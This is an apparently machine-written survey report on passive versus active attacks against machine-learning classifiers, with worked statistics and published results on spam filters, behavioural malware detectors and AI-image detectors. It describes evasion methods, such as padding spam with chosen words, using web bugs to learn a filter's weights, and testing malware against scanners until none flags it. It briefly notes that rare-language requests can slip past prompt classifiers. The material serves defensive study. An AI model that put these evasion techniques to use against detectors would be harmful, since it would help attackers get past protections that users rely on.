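# Passive and Active Attacks on Machine-Learning Classifiers: Unaltered Malicious Inputs Compared with Crafted Adversarial Examples

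## What makes an attacker passive or active

A malicious-input classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless ones, usually after training on labelled examples of both. Email providers use these classifiers to detect spam, antivirus companies to detect malicious software (malware), network operators to detect intrusions, and language model developers to detect dangerous requests. Passive attackers send a harmful item unchanged and succeed if the classifier happens to mistake it for a harmless one. Active attackers try to cause that mistake by changing what they send in a way that depends on the classifier.

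### The classifier and its errors

A spam filter has all the parts that matter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 paper on how spammers get past filters, set out the arithmetic of the most popular kind, the naive Bayes filter. It gives each message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

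The first term of the score reflects how much of the incoming mail is spam. Each other term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose half of all mail is spam, so the opening term is zero, and "refinance" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, while "Tuesday" occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages. With natural logarithms, "refinance" then has a weight of +3.0 and "Tuesday" a weight of −1.6. If the threshold is 2 and no other word has any weight, the filter blocks an offer to refinance a mortgage. If the same offer mentions a Tuesday deadline, its score drops to 1.4 and the filter delivers it.

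The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier catches, and the miss rate is one minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. A filter that blocks 950 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a TPR of 95%, a miss rate of 5% and an FPR of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. For example, a threshold of 1 instead of 2 would stop the Tuesday offer but also block every legitimate message that scores 1.4. So a TPR means little without its FPR. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a fixed FPR of 10%, which seems high, but they attributed it partly to users who had mislabelled mail or disagreed about what spam is.

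A TPR is also specific to a particular stream of malicious inputs. The training distribution is the mix of inputs from which the classifier learned, and the deployment distribution is the mix it meets in use. Many learning methods assume that the two are the same, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption. A difference between them is called a distribution shift, and attackers can easily cause one because they supply part of the data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, distinguish two ways to do this. The attacker can change the proportion of inputs that are malicious, or change what the malicious inputs look like. A spammer who sends ten times as much of the same spam changes only the proportion, so the TPR stays the same, although ten times as many spam messages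 reach an inbox.

How much an attacker can do to a classifier depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, allowed actions and resources. For example, a spammer might want to get any of several offers into inboxes. The spammer knows that the provider runs a statistical filter but doesn't know its weights, can word the offers in any way that still sells, and can send a few thousand test messages to their own account. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) divides the allowed actions into five action spaces, ranging from changes no human could notice to no restriction at all. It also considers whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether the game repeats. Passive and active attackers differ mainly in whether they move before or after the defender.

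### Alteration and dependence

Attacks differ in whether the attacker altered the input from what they would have sent without a classifier, and in whether the choice of input depends on the particular classifier. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations. The same message, such as a mortgage offer with a Tuesday deadline, could result from any of them.

| | Choice of input ignores the classifier | Choice of input depends on the classifier, usually through feedback |
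|---|---|---|
| Input unaltered | Passive attack: the offer really does end on Tuesday, and the spammer sends it as written | Selection attack: the spammer sends forty different offers as written, sees that the Tuesday one arrives, and mails only that one in bulk |
| Input altered | Blind change: the spammer appends words drawn at random from a dictionary, and "Tuesday" is among them | Crafted adversarial example: the spammer tests words against the filter, finds that "Tuesday" lowers the score, and adds it |

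The filter receives the same message and makes the same error in all four cases, so nobody could tell from the text whether the attacker was passive or active. The labels describe how the attacker came to send the message, and they matter once the defender responds.

This fits the broad definition of an adversarial example that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Much of the research literature uses a narrower definition, a small perturbation of an input that the model had handled correctly. The narrow definition suits photographs better than spam, because the reader of a spam email has no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues add that the important thing is that an adversary supplied the example. By itself, this would include the passive attacker's messages, but the broad definition excludes them because a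 passive spammer designs a message to sell mortgages, for example, rather than to make the model err.

Alteration seems to require an original, but an attacker who writes a message from scratch with the filter in mind never had one. The message therefore has to be compared with what the attacker would otherwise have sent, even if that message never existed. In practice, an investigator will often have to guess what it would have been.

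An attack can depend on the classifier to varying degrees. This dependence usually comes through feedback, but an attacker may instead have a copy of the filter, or train a surrogate classifier on similar data and work against that. Few attackers know nothing about their target. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. If that knowledge were enough to make an attack active, almost all attacks would be active.

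One of Lowd and Meek's methods is a borderline case. The spammer adds words to the message that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in public archives of spam. This is technically a blind change, because the spammer has learned nothing from the target filter. Yet the method for choosing the words closely resembles the way a naive Bayes filter sets its weights, and Lowd and Meek note that it could recover those weights exactly if the spammer had the filter's exact training data and configuration. The word list is therefore a crude substitute for the filter. Adding random dictionary words is a much clearer case of a blind change, because it involves no guess about what any filter has learned.

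### Why dependence matters more

Gilmer and colleagues argue that it matters whether an attacker's inputs depend on the defender's model. If the attacker produces inputs without using the model, the procedure, however elaborate, defines a probability distribution Q over inputs that is the same whichever model f the defender deploys. The defender can collect a sample from Q, label it, and use it to train a new model that does better. The attacker's next batch also comes from Q, so the improvement carries over.

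If the attacker's procedure consults the model, it produces inputs from a different distribution, Q(f), for each model f. The defender samples Q(f), trains a new model f′ that handles the sample well, and deploys it. The attacker's procedure then produces inputs from Q(f′), none of which the defender has seen, so a low miss rate on the old sample is no evidence about the miss rate on the new inputs.

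Barreno and colleagues (2010) already included this dependence in their notation. They write the attacker's procedure at test time as a function that takes some data and the classifier and returns a distribution over inputs. The passive attacker and the blind changer are the special case in which the classifier does not affect that distribution.

Gilmer and colleagues use the order in which attacker and defender move to explain why several defences failed. Several research groups had proposed detecting adversarial examples by their statistics, on the grounds that such inputs differ measurably from natural ones. This works as long as the attacker has to move first. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that this cycle might have been avoided if each paper had stated the order of moves.

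By this argument, whether attackers use information about the filter matters more than whether they alter the message, so an attacker who makes blind changes is still passive. A spammer who adds random dictionary words today will draw from the same dictionary tomorrow, and a filter trained on such spam can learn to recognize it.

The selection attack counts as active, like the crafted example, although the attacker alters nothing. The pool of offers may be fixed, but the spammer bulk-mails the ones that the current filter misses. If the defender retrains, the spammer tries the pool again and keeps whatever the new filter misses. An attacker who only selects can never leave Q, so each improvement of the TPR on Q leaves fewer missed inputs to find, whereas one who crafts inputs can also search outside Q, in regions where the defender may have no data.

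Q is fixed only with respect to the model. It can still drift for other reasons: mortgage offers follow interest rates, and malware authors write new programs for new purposes. The defender also has to collect samples and label them correctly, which is easy for spam and hard for anything rare. Retraining on them will improve the model but may not make it good. If some spam looks just like legitimate mail in every feature the filter uses, no number of samples will separate the two at a tolerable FPR.

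The active attacker's advantage is also limited. Q(f) changes only when the attacker updates it, so a defender who retrains faster than the attacker adapts faces a nearly fixed distribution for a while. Lowd and Meek knew of no remedy for their own attacks except frequent retraining, and they hoped defenders could do it quickly enough to stay ahead.

### Where the established taxonomies put the two attackers

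Most of the vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from a group at Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, in which the adversary tampers with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any false negative. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added the theft of private information as another kind of security violation.

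Passive and active attackers both act after training, and both want false negatives. In this scheme, both carry out exploratory integrity attacks, which Biggio and Roli say researchers now more commonly call evasion. How well the passive attacker fits this category depends on the definition. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues defined exploratory attacks as ones that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training", which can include an unaltered spam message that gets past the filter. Under their narrower 2006 definition, which Huang and colleagues kept, an exploratory attacker uses probing or offline analysis to discover information about the learner. Biggio, Fumera and Roli likewise describe an attack that exploits knowledge of the trained classifier. The passive attacker fits these narrower descriptions less well because it neither has nor seeks such knowledge.

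The 2006 paper goes further and uses "attack" only for acts against the learner, calling acts against the computer system behind it "intrusions". By that usage, someone who sends an ordinary, unmodified exploit that the detector misses has carried out an intrusion but not an attack.

Selection attacks fit the published definitions much more easily. The 2006 table describes the indiscriminate exploratory integrity attack as finding a permitted intrusion, which is what the spammer with forty offers is doing. Huang and colleagues cover both crafting and selection when they write that an integrity attacker will try to create or discover false negatives.

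The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the latest edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. Like the older scheme, NIST (2025) classes evasion as an integrity violation at deployment time, but it requires the attacker to modify test samples into adversarial examples. It also excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures outside adversarial use. Neither statement covers a passive attacker, who exploits the classifier's ordinary inaccuracy without altering the input. A developer who checks defences against each entry in the taxonomy could therefore finish without asking how often the classifier misses harmful inputs that nobody has disguised.

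### Other meanings of "passive"

The names themselves are not settled, and a reader who goes to the literature will find "passive" in at least three other senses.

In cryptography, a passive attacker intercepts messages without sending any, so a spammer who sends unaltered spam would not count as passive. Cryptographers use the terms in a related sense for protocols among several parties, where a passive party follows the protocol and an active party may deviate from it in any way.

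Researchers who study privacy attacks distinguish passive from active attackers by whether they interfere with training. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) examine how a participant in joint training might extract information about other people's data. Their passive adversary only observes the legitimate updates to the model, while the active one influences training so that the model leaks more. They criticize earlier papers for using the terms inconsistently, and add the prefixes "ML-" and "crypto-" to separate the machine-learning meanings from the cryptographic ones. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (2024), a survey of attacks on networked devices, similarly distinguishes observing a model from interfering with it or its training data. Watching a classifier's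 outputs to learn how it behaves is passive under the survey's definition, but it is usually the first step of an active attack on a spam filter.

Early spam research comes closest to this report's use of the terms. Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if the spammer gets no feedback from the filter, and active if the spammer can send it test messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) follows them. Their distinction is roughly about whether the attack depends on the filter, and it leaves out whether the spammer alters the message. All of Lowd and Meek's passive attacks add words to the message, so their statements about passive attacks don't cover unaltered spam.

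Whether an attacker is passive or active depends on both the attacker and the classifier. Suppose a company checks each incoming file with a signature scanner, which looks for byte sequences known from earlier malware, and then with a behavioural detector, which runs the file and monitors its behaviour. (The scanner need not be a learned model. Gilmer and colleagues observe that constructed inputs can also fool hand-written rules and human reviewers.) A malware author rewrites a file, testing each version until the scanner no longer reports it. This is an active attack on the scanner. But Biggio and Roli point out that inserting code that never executes does not affect a detector that relies on dynamic analysis. If the author's changes consist only of such code, the program behaves as it did before, and the author is passive towards the behavioural detector.

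The defender could then treat the behaviour of such files as a fixed distribution and learn from samples of it, however often the author changes the disguise. This works only while the author learns nothing about the second detector. An author who can see whether a file got through the whole chain gets feedback on both classifiers, and may start changing what the program does.

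## How unaltered malicious inputs get past a classifier

A passive attacker depends on errors that the classifier would make anyway, which have three sources. The first is overlap, where some malicious inputs match benign ones in every feature the classifier uses. The second is a badly learned boundary, where the features differ but the model draws the line between malicious and benign inputs in the wrong place, perhaps because of wrong labels or a misleading pattern in its training data. The third is distribution shift, for instance when a spammer moves from mortgages to cryptocurrency, or when someone sends a dangerous request in a language that was rare in a prompt classifier's training data.

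The attacker gains equally from all of these. The defender can correct a misplaced boundary with better training and can often correct for a shift by collecting new data, but overlap remains until the defender finds new features.

### How overlap limits every detector

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input can come from both.

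Let M be the distribution of malicious inputs, B the distribution of benign ones, and F the set of inputs that some classifier flags. The TPR is then the probability of F under M, and the FPR is its probability under B, so:

TPR − FPR = M(F) − B(F) ≤ the largest value of |M(E) − B(E)| over all sets E = TV

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The derivation assumes only that the classifier flags some inputs and passes the rest, so the limit holds for every model and threshold. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reach the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, which gives the smallest total error that any test between two distributions can have. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the limit as an overall error rate. If malicious and benign inputs are equally common, the best possible classifier misclassifies a share ½(1 − TV) of them, which is half when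 TV is 0, the same as random guessing.

The TV depends on which features the classifier uses. If a spam filter counts words and ignores their order, two messages with the same words become the same input, even if one is a fraud and the other a warning about it. Throwing away information can lower the TV but never raise it. A filter that also used the sender's address might separate messages that a filter using only word counts could not.

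The inequality also lets us use a classifier's measured TPR and FPR to put a lower bound on the TV. If a classifier has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 10%, the TV must be at least 0.7, apart from sampling error. If another classifier using the same features catches only 20% of malicious inputs at that FPR, overlap can't be the reason. Poor results don't similarly show that overlap is large, because a classifier can fail for other reasons.

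### A worked example with two normal curves

Suppose a filter gives each input a score. Benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and malicious scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the defender has to set the threshold at 2.33. This is 0.33 above the malicious mean, so only about 37% of malicious inputs exceed it. The other 63% get through without the attacker altering them.

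In this example, no other rule based on the score would catch more malicious inputs at the same FPR than a simple threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at a given FPR flags the inputs with the highest ratio of malicious to benign density, and here that ratio rises steadily with the score.

| FPR | Threshold | TPR of the best detector | Limit given by FPR + TV |
|---|---|---|---|
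| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 69% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 73% |
| 16% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |

The total variation distance between the two curves is 0.68, so the share of attacks a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by at most 68 percentage points. The best detector reaches this limit only at a threshold of 1, where the curves cross, and falls far short of it at low FPRs. At an FPR of 1%, for example, the limit is 69%, but even the best detector would catch far fewer attacks.

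A classifier can score well on a summary measure and still miss many attacks. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random benign one. In this example the AUROC is 92%, but almost two-thirds of attacks get through at a false positive rate of 1%.

### The dispute over AI-written text

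This limit is best known from work on detecting AI-written text. Such text isn't necessarily malicious, but the limit applies to any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can have an AUROC above ½ + TV − TV²/2. They derive this formula by averaging the limit on the TPR over all values of the FPR. They also give an example for plagiarism checks, where false accusations are harmful: a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% needs a TV of at least 0.89. In the example with two normal curves, it would need a TV of about 0.93.

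Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better language models imitate human writing more closely, which lowers the TV. They present this as an assumption because the true TV between two kinds of text is extremely difficult to estimate. They support it with exact TV calculations for small networks trained on an artificial language and with TV estimates for GPT-2, an early language model. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original text. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) discusses the same limit for generated images.

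Chakraborty and colleagues reply that this is too pessimistic whenever the detector can examine several texts from one source, such as a suspected bot's posts. They show that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between batches of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially as the batch grows. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so it is large when the distributions are close.

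In the two-curve example, if the filter averages the scores of four independent messages from each sender, the averages spread half as widely as single scores, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rises from 37% to 95%. But the filter must know that the messages share a sender, and four copies of one message contain no more evidence than one. The single-input limit still applies when a spammer uses each account once or a malware author needs only one file to get through. *Who Wrote This?* similarly notes that a longer text may contain more evidence, but that the formula alone does not guarantee that the error will approach zero.

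*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that neither result covers the case where human writing varies between people and the detector does not know each person's distribution. Benign email varies in the same way. Suppose a mortgage broker's legitimate messages have a mean score of 1 instead of 0. At the threshold of 2.33, the filter would block about 9% of them, although its FPR over all users would still be close to 1%.

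### Malware detectors on real computers

A behavioural malware detector classifies a program by its trace, a record of actions such as creating files and starting processes. Researchers usually collect traces by running programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for analysis. A detector on a customer's computer can't wait for a sandbox run, so it has to use the program's actions on that computer. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how much this difference affects detection.

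They used about 1 million traces from 26,000 programs, which an antivirus company had recorded on its customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. Only about 900 of the programs were malware. For comparison, they gathered traces from two commercial sandboxes, covering about 150,000 programs from the same period. They then trained three types of model from earlier research, using programs first seen before April 2018, and tested them on later ones.

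Models trained and tested on sandbox traces caught about 95% of malicious traces at a false positive rate of 1%, in line with earlier studies. On traces from customers' computers, the best sandbox-trained models caught about 17%, and models trained on customers' traces caught about 49%.

The models with a TPR of 49% used the same kind of trace, so the TV between malicious and benign programs on customers' computers must be roughly 0.48 or more. Overlap therefore can't explain the drop to 17%. Training on the wrong data lowered the TPR from 49% to 17%. The drop from 95% to 49% has more than one cause, and the main one that Kaya and colleagues found is that the programs themselves were harder to classify.

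The antivirus company recorded a trace only if its earlier defences, such as blocklists and signatures, had not determined whether the program was malicious, so all 900 malware samples had already escaped those defences. Kaya and colleagues estimated the effect by resampling the malware in their sandbox test set to match how common each family was on customers' computers. With the same model and the same sandbox, the TPR fell from 93% to 63%. Malware from no known family was especially hard to catch, and it made up 24% of the malware on customers' computers but only 5% in the sandbox set.

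This selection also means that the 49% TPR describes only the last stage, not the whole product. In an example from Kaya and colleagues, a product's earlier stages catch 95% of malware and its behavioural stage catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural stage caught 49% instead, the total would still be about 97%. However, the malware that gets past every stage is what infects customers, and all the samples in this dataset had caused real infections.

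The benign programs that reached the last stage were also hard to classify. Almost 8% of them were Microsoft programs, nearly all updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. These updates make sensitive changes to the computer, as malware does. When Kaya and colleagues used them as the only benign programs in the test, the AUROC of a model trained on customers' traces fell from 88% to 63%. This looks like a real overlap in behaviour, but a different feature, such as the publisher's digital signature, would probably separate most of the updates from malware.

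Models trained in a sandbox had also learned patterns that were true only there. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such patterns, which they attribute to each sandbox's setup and installed applications. One file name containing "SogouExp" appeared in the traces of 9% of the programs in one sandbox, and all of those programs were malware. On customers' computers, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious.

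Trace length was misleading in a similar way. Much malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and stops early if it is, so the models learned to treat very short traces as suspicious. On a customer's computer, the same malware runs normally and its trace is no shorter than a benign program's. The sandbox also missed much of what benign programs do. For example, neither sandbox trace of the launcher for the game platform Roblox showed a game starting, presumably because nobody was there to click on one.

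A program's behaviour varied even among customers' computers. On a scale where 0 means two traces are nearly identical, traces of the WannaCry ransomware were 0.16 apart on average within one sandbox and 0.44 apart between customers. A model could therefore detect a program on one computer and miss it on another, which gives a passive attacker with many targets several chances to avoid detection.

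Some training labels were also wrong. Kaya and colleagues labelled a program as malware if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. This rule labelled 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the training set as malware, and the model then gave Roblox programs in the test set an average malware score of 40%. An error like this raises the FPR, and raising the threshold to bring the FPR back down lets more malware through.

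Kaya and colleagues tried to improve the models by matching the mix of malware families in training to the mix on customers' computers, softening the labels of doubtful programs, and training the models to give consistent answers for different traces of the same program. Combinations of these changes helped only a little, raising the TPR from 17% to 22% for sandbox-trained models and from 49% to 52% for the others. More data would probably help, because the TPR rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the training data grew from a quarter to a half to all of the customers' traces. Kaya and colleagues doubt that the TPR would ever reach 95%. It is unknown how many of the remaining misses are due to overlap.

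The exact figures may not be reliable, because the data is from 2018 and one company, and the test set had only about 400 malware samples. Kaya and colleagues also chose their best 20 models by performance on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would be in use.

The malware authors in this dataset were mostly passive towards the behavioural models, even if they had disguised their files from signature scanners or added checks for sandboxes. Kaya (2023) writes in his dissertation, *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, that adversaries in this field gain leverage "naturally without deliberately perturbing inputs".

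### Decay over time

A model trained on sandbox data does badly as soon as it is used on a customer's computer. Other shifts in the data build up slowly as new malware replaces old. Researchers call this gradual change concept drift.

For years, many tests did not measure this decay. If a researcher splits a malware collection at random, the training set will include programs that appeared after some of those in the test set. The model can then recognize a malware family because it has trained on later versions, which no deployed detector could do. Kaya and colleagues say that such splits led researchers to overestimate many malware detectors. *TESSERACT*, a 2019 USENIX Security Symposium paper, set out to eliminate this bias, and current work on drift such as *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites it.

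Kaya and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Barbero and others in which performance fell by more than 50% over two years. They note that drift over time had mainly affected malware, whereas the shift they measured themselves, from sandboxes to customers' computers, also changed the traces of benign programs.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) examined how the decay happens. They trained decision trees on six malware families from successive periods of EMBER2024, a large malware dataset, and compared the rules the trees learned. When they used two-month periods and compared the rules by feature importance, larger changes in the rules tended to go with larger losses of accuracy for every pair of families. No other method they tried was as consistent. This suggests that a defender could detect decay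 from changes in the rules, although a correlation doesn't show how fast a particular detector will get worse.

Dates are a weak point in all such measurements. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that a malware sample's creation date is generally not available. Researchers often substitute the date the file was first seen. A program that circulated unnoticed for a year will look new, so a measured decay curve may be flatter or steeper than the real one.

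Active attacks also cause some drift. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and change the code until no scanner flags it. These attacks on the scanners also shift the distribution that every other detector faces. A research model's decay therefore fairly measures ordinary drift only if the model does not resemble the scanners.

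### Image detectors and new generators

Detectors of synthetic images face a more abrupt shift, because a new image generator can reach millions of users within days. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained face classifiers on six datasets of real and fake faces. Each classifier was 94–99% accurate on fakes from the methods in its training data. Accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of random guessing, on fakes from a different method.

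Cao and Gong describe using a new method as a way for an attacker to evade detection. But someone who switches to a new generator only because it makes better pictures is still passive, unlike someone who tests several generators against the detector and keeps the one that evades it.

Later detectors have the same weakness. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected 126,600 images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026, and matched them by topic with as many real images. They tested 15 published detectors as released, and most had an accuracy close to 50%. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. The table shows five of the detectors, with the FPR calculated from the share of real images they classified correctly.

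| Detector and year | TPR as released | FPR as released | TPR after retraining | FPR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND, 2020 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 86.6% | 16.9% |
| UnivFD, 2023 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 79.2% | 22.1% |
| AIDE, 2025 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
| BSF, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 63.5% |
| LTD, 2026 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 23.6% |

The released version of AIDE labeled almost every image as real and detected one fake in a thousand. After retraining, its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 74 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the benchmark's real and generated images must be at least about 0.74. Overlap between the two sets of images therefore did not cause the original failure. BSF still performed poorly after retraining. Its method may discard the evidence that the other detectors use, or it may have learned badly from this data.

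Ding and colleagues re-encoded every image in the benchmark as a JPEG to stop detectors from relying on differences in file format. This compression may have erased some of the traces that the released detectors use, so new generators may not account for all of the failure. The retrained detectors also had an easier task, because their training set included images from all 26 generators. Their results show that generated images can be distinguished from real ones, but not how well a detector would do on images from a generator it wasn't trained on.

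Some detectors lose less accuracy on newer images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports accuracy separately for 33 generators. B-Free, a detector tested as released, was 98.5% accurate on images from version 5 of the generator Midjourney, 88.5% on version 6.1 and 77.0% on version 7, but 92.9% on Nano Banana Pro, a newer generator from Google. Another detector, PatchCraft, improved from 70.6% to 85.8% over the same three Midjourney versions. Newer images are not always harder to detect, and a defender can't easily predict which generator will lower a detector's accuracy.

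Customized generators cause a smaller but still noticeable loss of accuracy. Many people adjust a public generator to get a particular style, usually without trying to evade a detector. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called D³ on images from 16 such customized models, as well as on images that attackers had crafted to fool detectors. D³'s developers had claimed 97.9% accuracy on familiar kinds of images, but it scored between 69% and 89% on images from the customized models.

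A detector may also fail on a new generator because its threshold is in the wrong place, even though it still ranks most fakes above most real images. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) corrects this by recalibrating the detector's output. The detector Effort, trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, had an average accuracy of 91.4% across eight generators. Recalibration raised the average to 96.6%, and raised accuracy on the hardest generator from 78.8% to 96.6%. An unsupervised version of the correction did almost as well.

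Moving the threshold can't help a detector whose scores no longer distinguish real images from fakes, as happened with Effort on AIGI-26. Its average precision, which measures ranking without depending on any threshold, was 45.8%, when random scores would give about 50%. After retraining, Effort's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 70.3%.

In *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), the performance of image detectors depended more on which generator produced the images than on whether real and generated images were similar in content and visual quality. From a pool of real images and images by 42 generators, the researchers selected those for which both classes were about equally common among images with similar content and quality. The average AUROC of detectors they had not retrained fell only from 0.826 to 0.809. It fell to 0.723 when they restricted the selection to the hardest generators.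 Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that low-level traces in the pixels could still separate the classes, so their selection does not make the classes overlap in everything that a detector can measure.

Ordinary processing also causes shift, since images online have often been resized, recompressed or captured in screenshots. Gushchin and colleagues applied chains of one to five such changes to their test images. The AUROC of DIRE, a detector they had retrained, fell from 0.97 on clean test images to 0.78 on processed ones. On the hardest processed set, the best detector without retraining reached 0.550 and the best retrained one 0.752. The possible changes included some deliberate attacks on detectors, so these figures don't measure passive attacks alone.

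Much of the loss came from real photographs that the detectors mistook for generated ones after processing. A platform that wants to keep its false positive rate at 1% would then have to raise the threshold, which would let more generated images through. The person who uploads them doesn't have to process anything, because the platform's compression and the habits of other users have already made the detector less reliable.

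## Blind changes, repeated tries and the habits of real attackers

In the early 2000s, spammers began making blind changes to their messages, padding them with random words to confuse the new statistical filters. Several researchers tested whether this worked, and how much more a spammer could achieve by learning which messages got past the filters.

### Padding spam with and without feedback

John Graham-Cumming, of the spam filter project POPFile, tested attacks with and without feedback on POPFile's filter and presented the results at MIT in 2004. Without feedback, he added random words to a short spam message, and the filter delivered only 0.04% of the modified messages. To get feedback, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when the message is opened. Whenever a message arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words it contained.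 After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He points out in Virus Bulletin that the user could have prevented this by turning off remote images.

Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, had already explained why random words should fail. The words that lower a message's score most include the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work. These differ from person to person, so a spammer can't know them in advance. A web bug gradually reveals them. Without that information, spammers were doing badly. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that some spam was now designed to get past Bayesian filters, but that his own filtering rate was still over 99.7%.

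Random words did better in another test. In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software and added between 10 and 400 words to it. They used either random dictionary words or common English words, and made 1,000 versions of each length. They ran these through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which has a third category for messages it can't classify confidently, gave these results:

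| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

The summary in Virus Bulletin says that 100 random words or 50 common ones were enough to defeat SpamBayes. But at those lengths SpamBayes classified none of the messages as legitimate and marked most as unsure, so the attack's success depended on what users did with mail marked unsure.

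Wittel and Wu thought their results might differ from Graham-Cumming's because the filters had different training mail or calculated scores differently. The choice of message probably matters too. Critics complained that Wittel and Wu's had very few headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, repeated the test with common words and found the filter even weaker. With 50 words added, it accepted 319 of 1,000 messages as legitimate. But Meyer's filter gave the original advertisement a spam score of only 0.93, compared with 1.0 in Wittel and Wu's test, so a smaller drop in score was enough to get the message through.

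Lowd and Meek used much more data, training their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them by logistic regression. Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch, because so many spammers were already doing this that a random word had become a sign of spam. This is expected when a filter learns from a fixed distribution of blind changes.

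Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and words found by testing the filter worked better still. This table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages it took to find them.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maxent: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
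| Comparing English with spam, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Taking the first good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures without feedback somewhat understate the spammer's difficulty, because each comes from whichever of four collections of English worked best against that filter, and a spammer without feedback couldn't have known which one to use. News articles were the best collection against naive Bayes but the worst against maxent, where a spammer would have needed 735 words from them.

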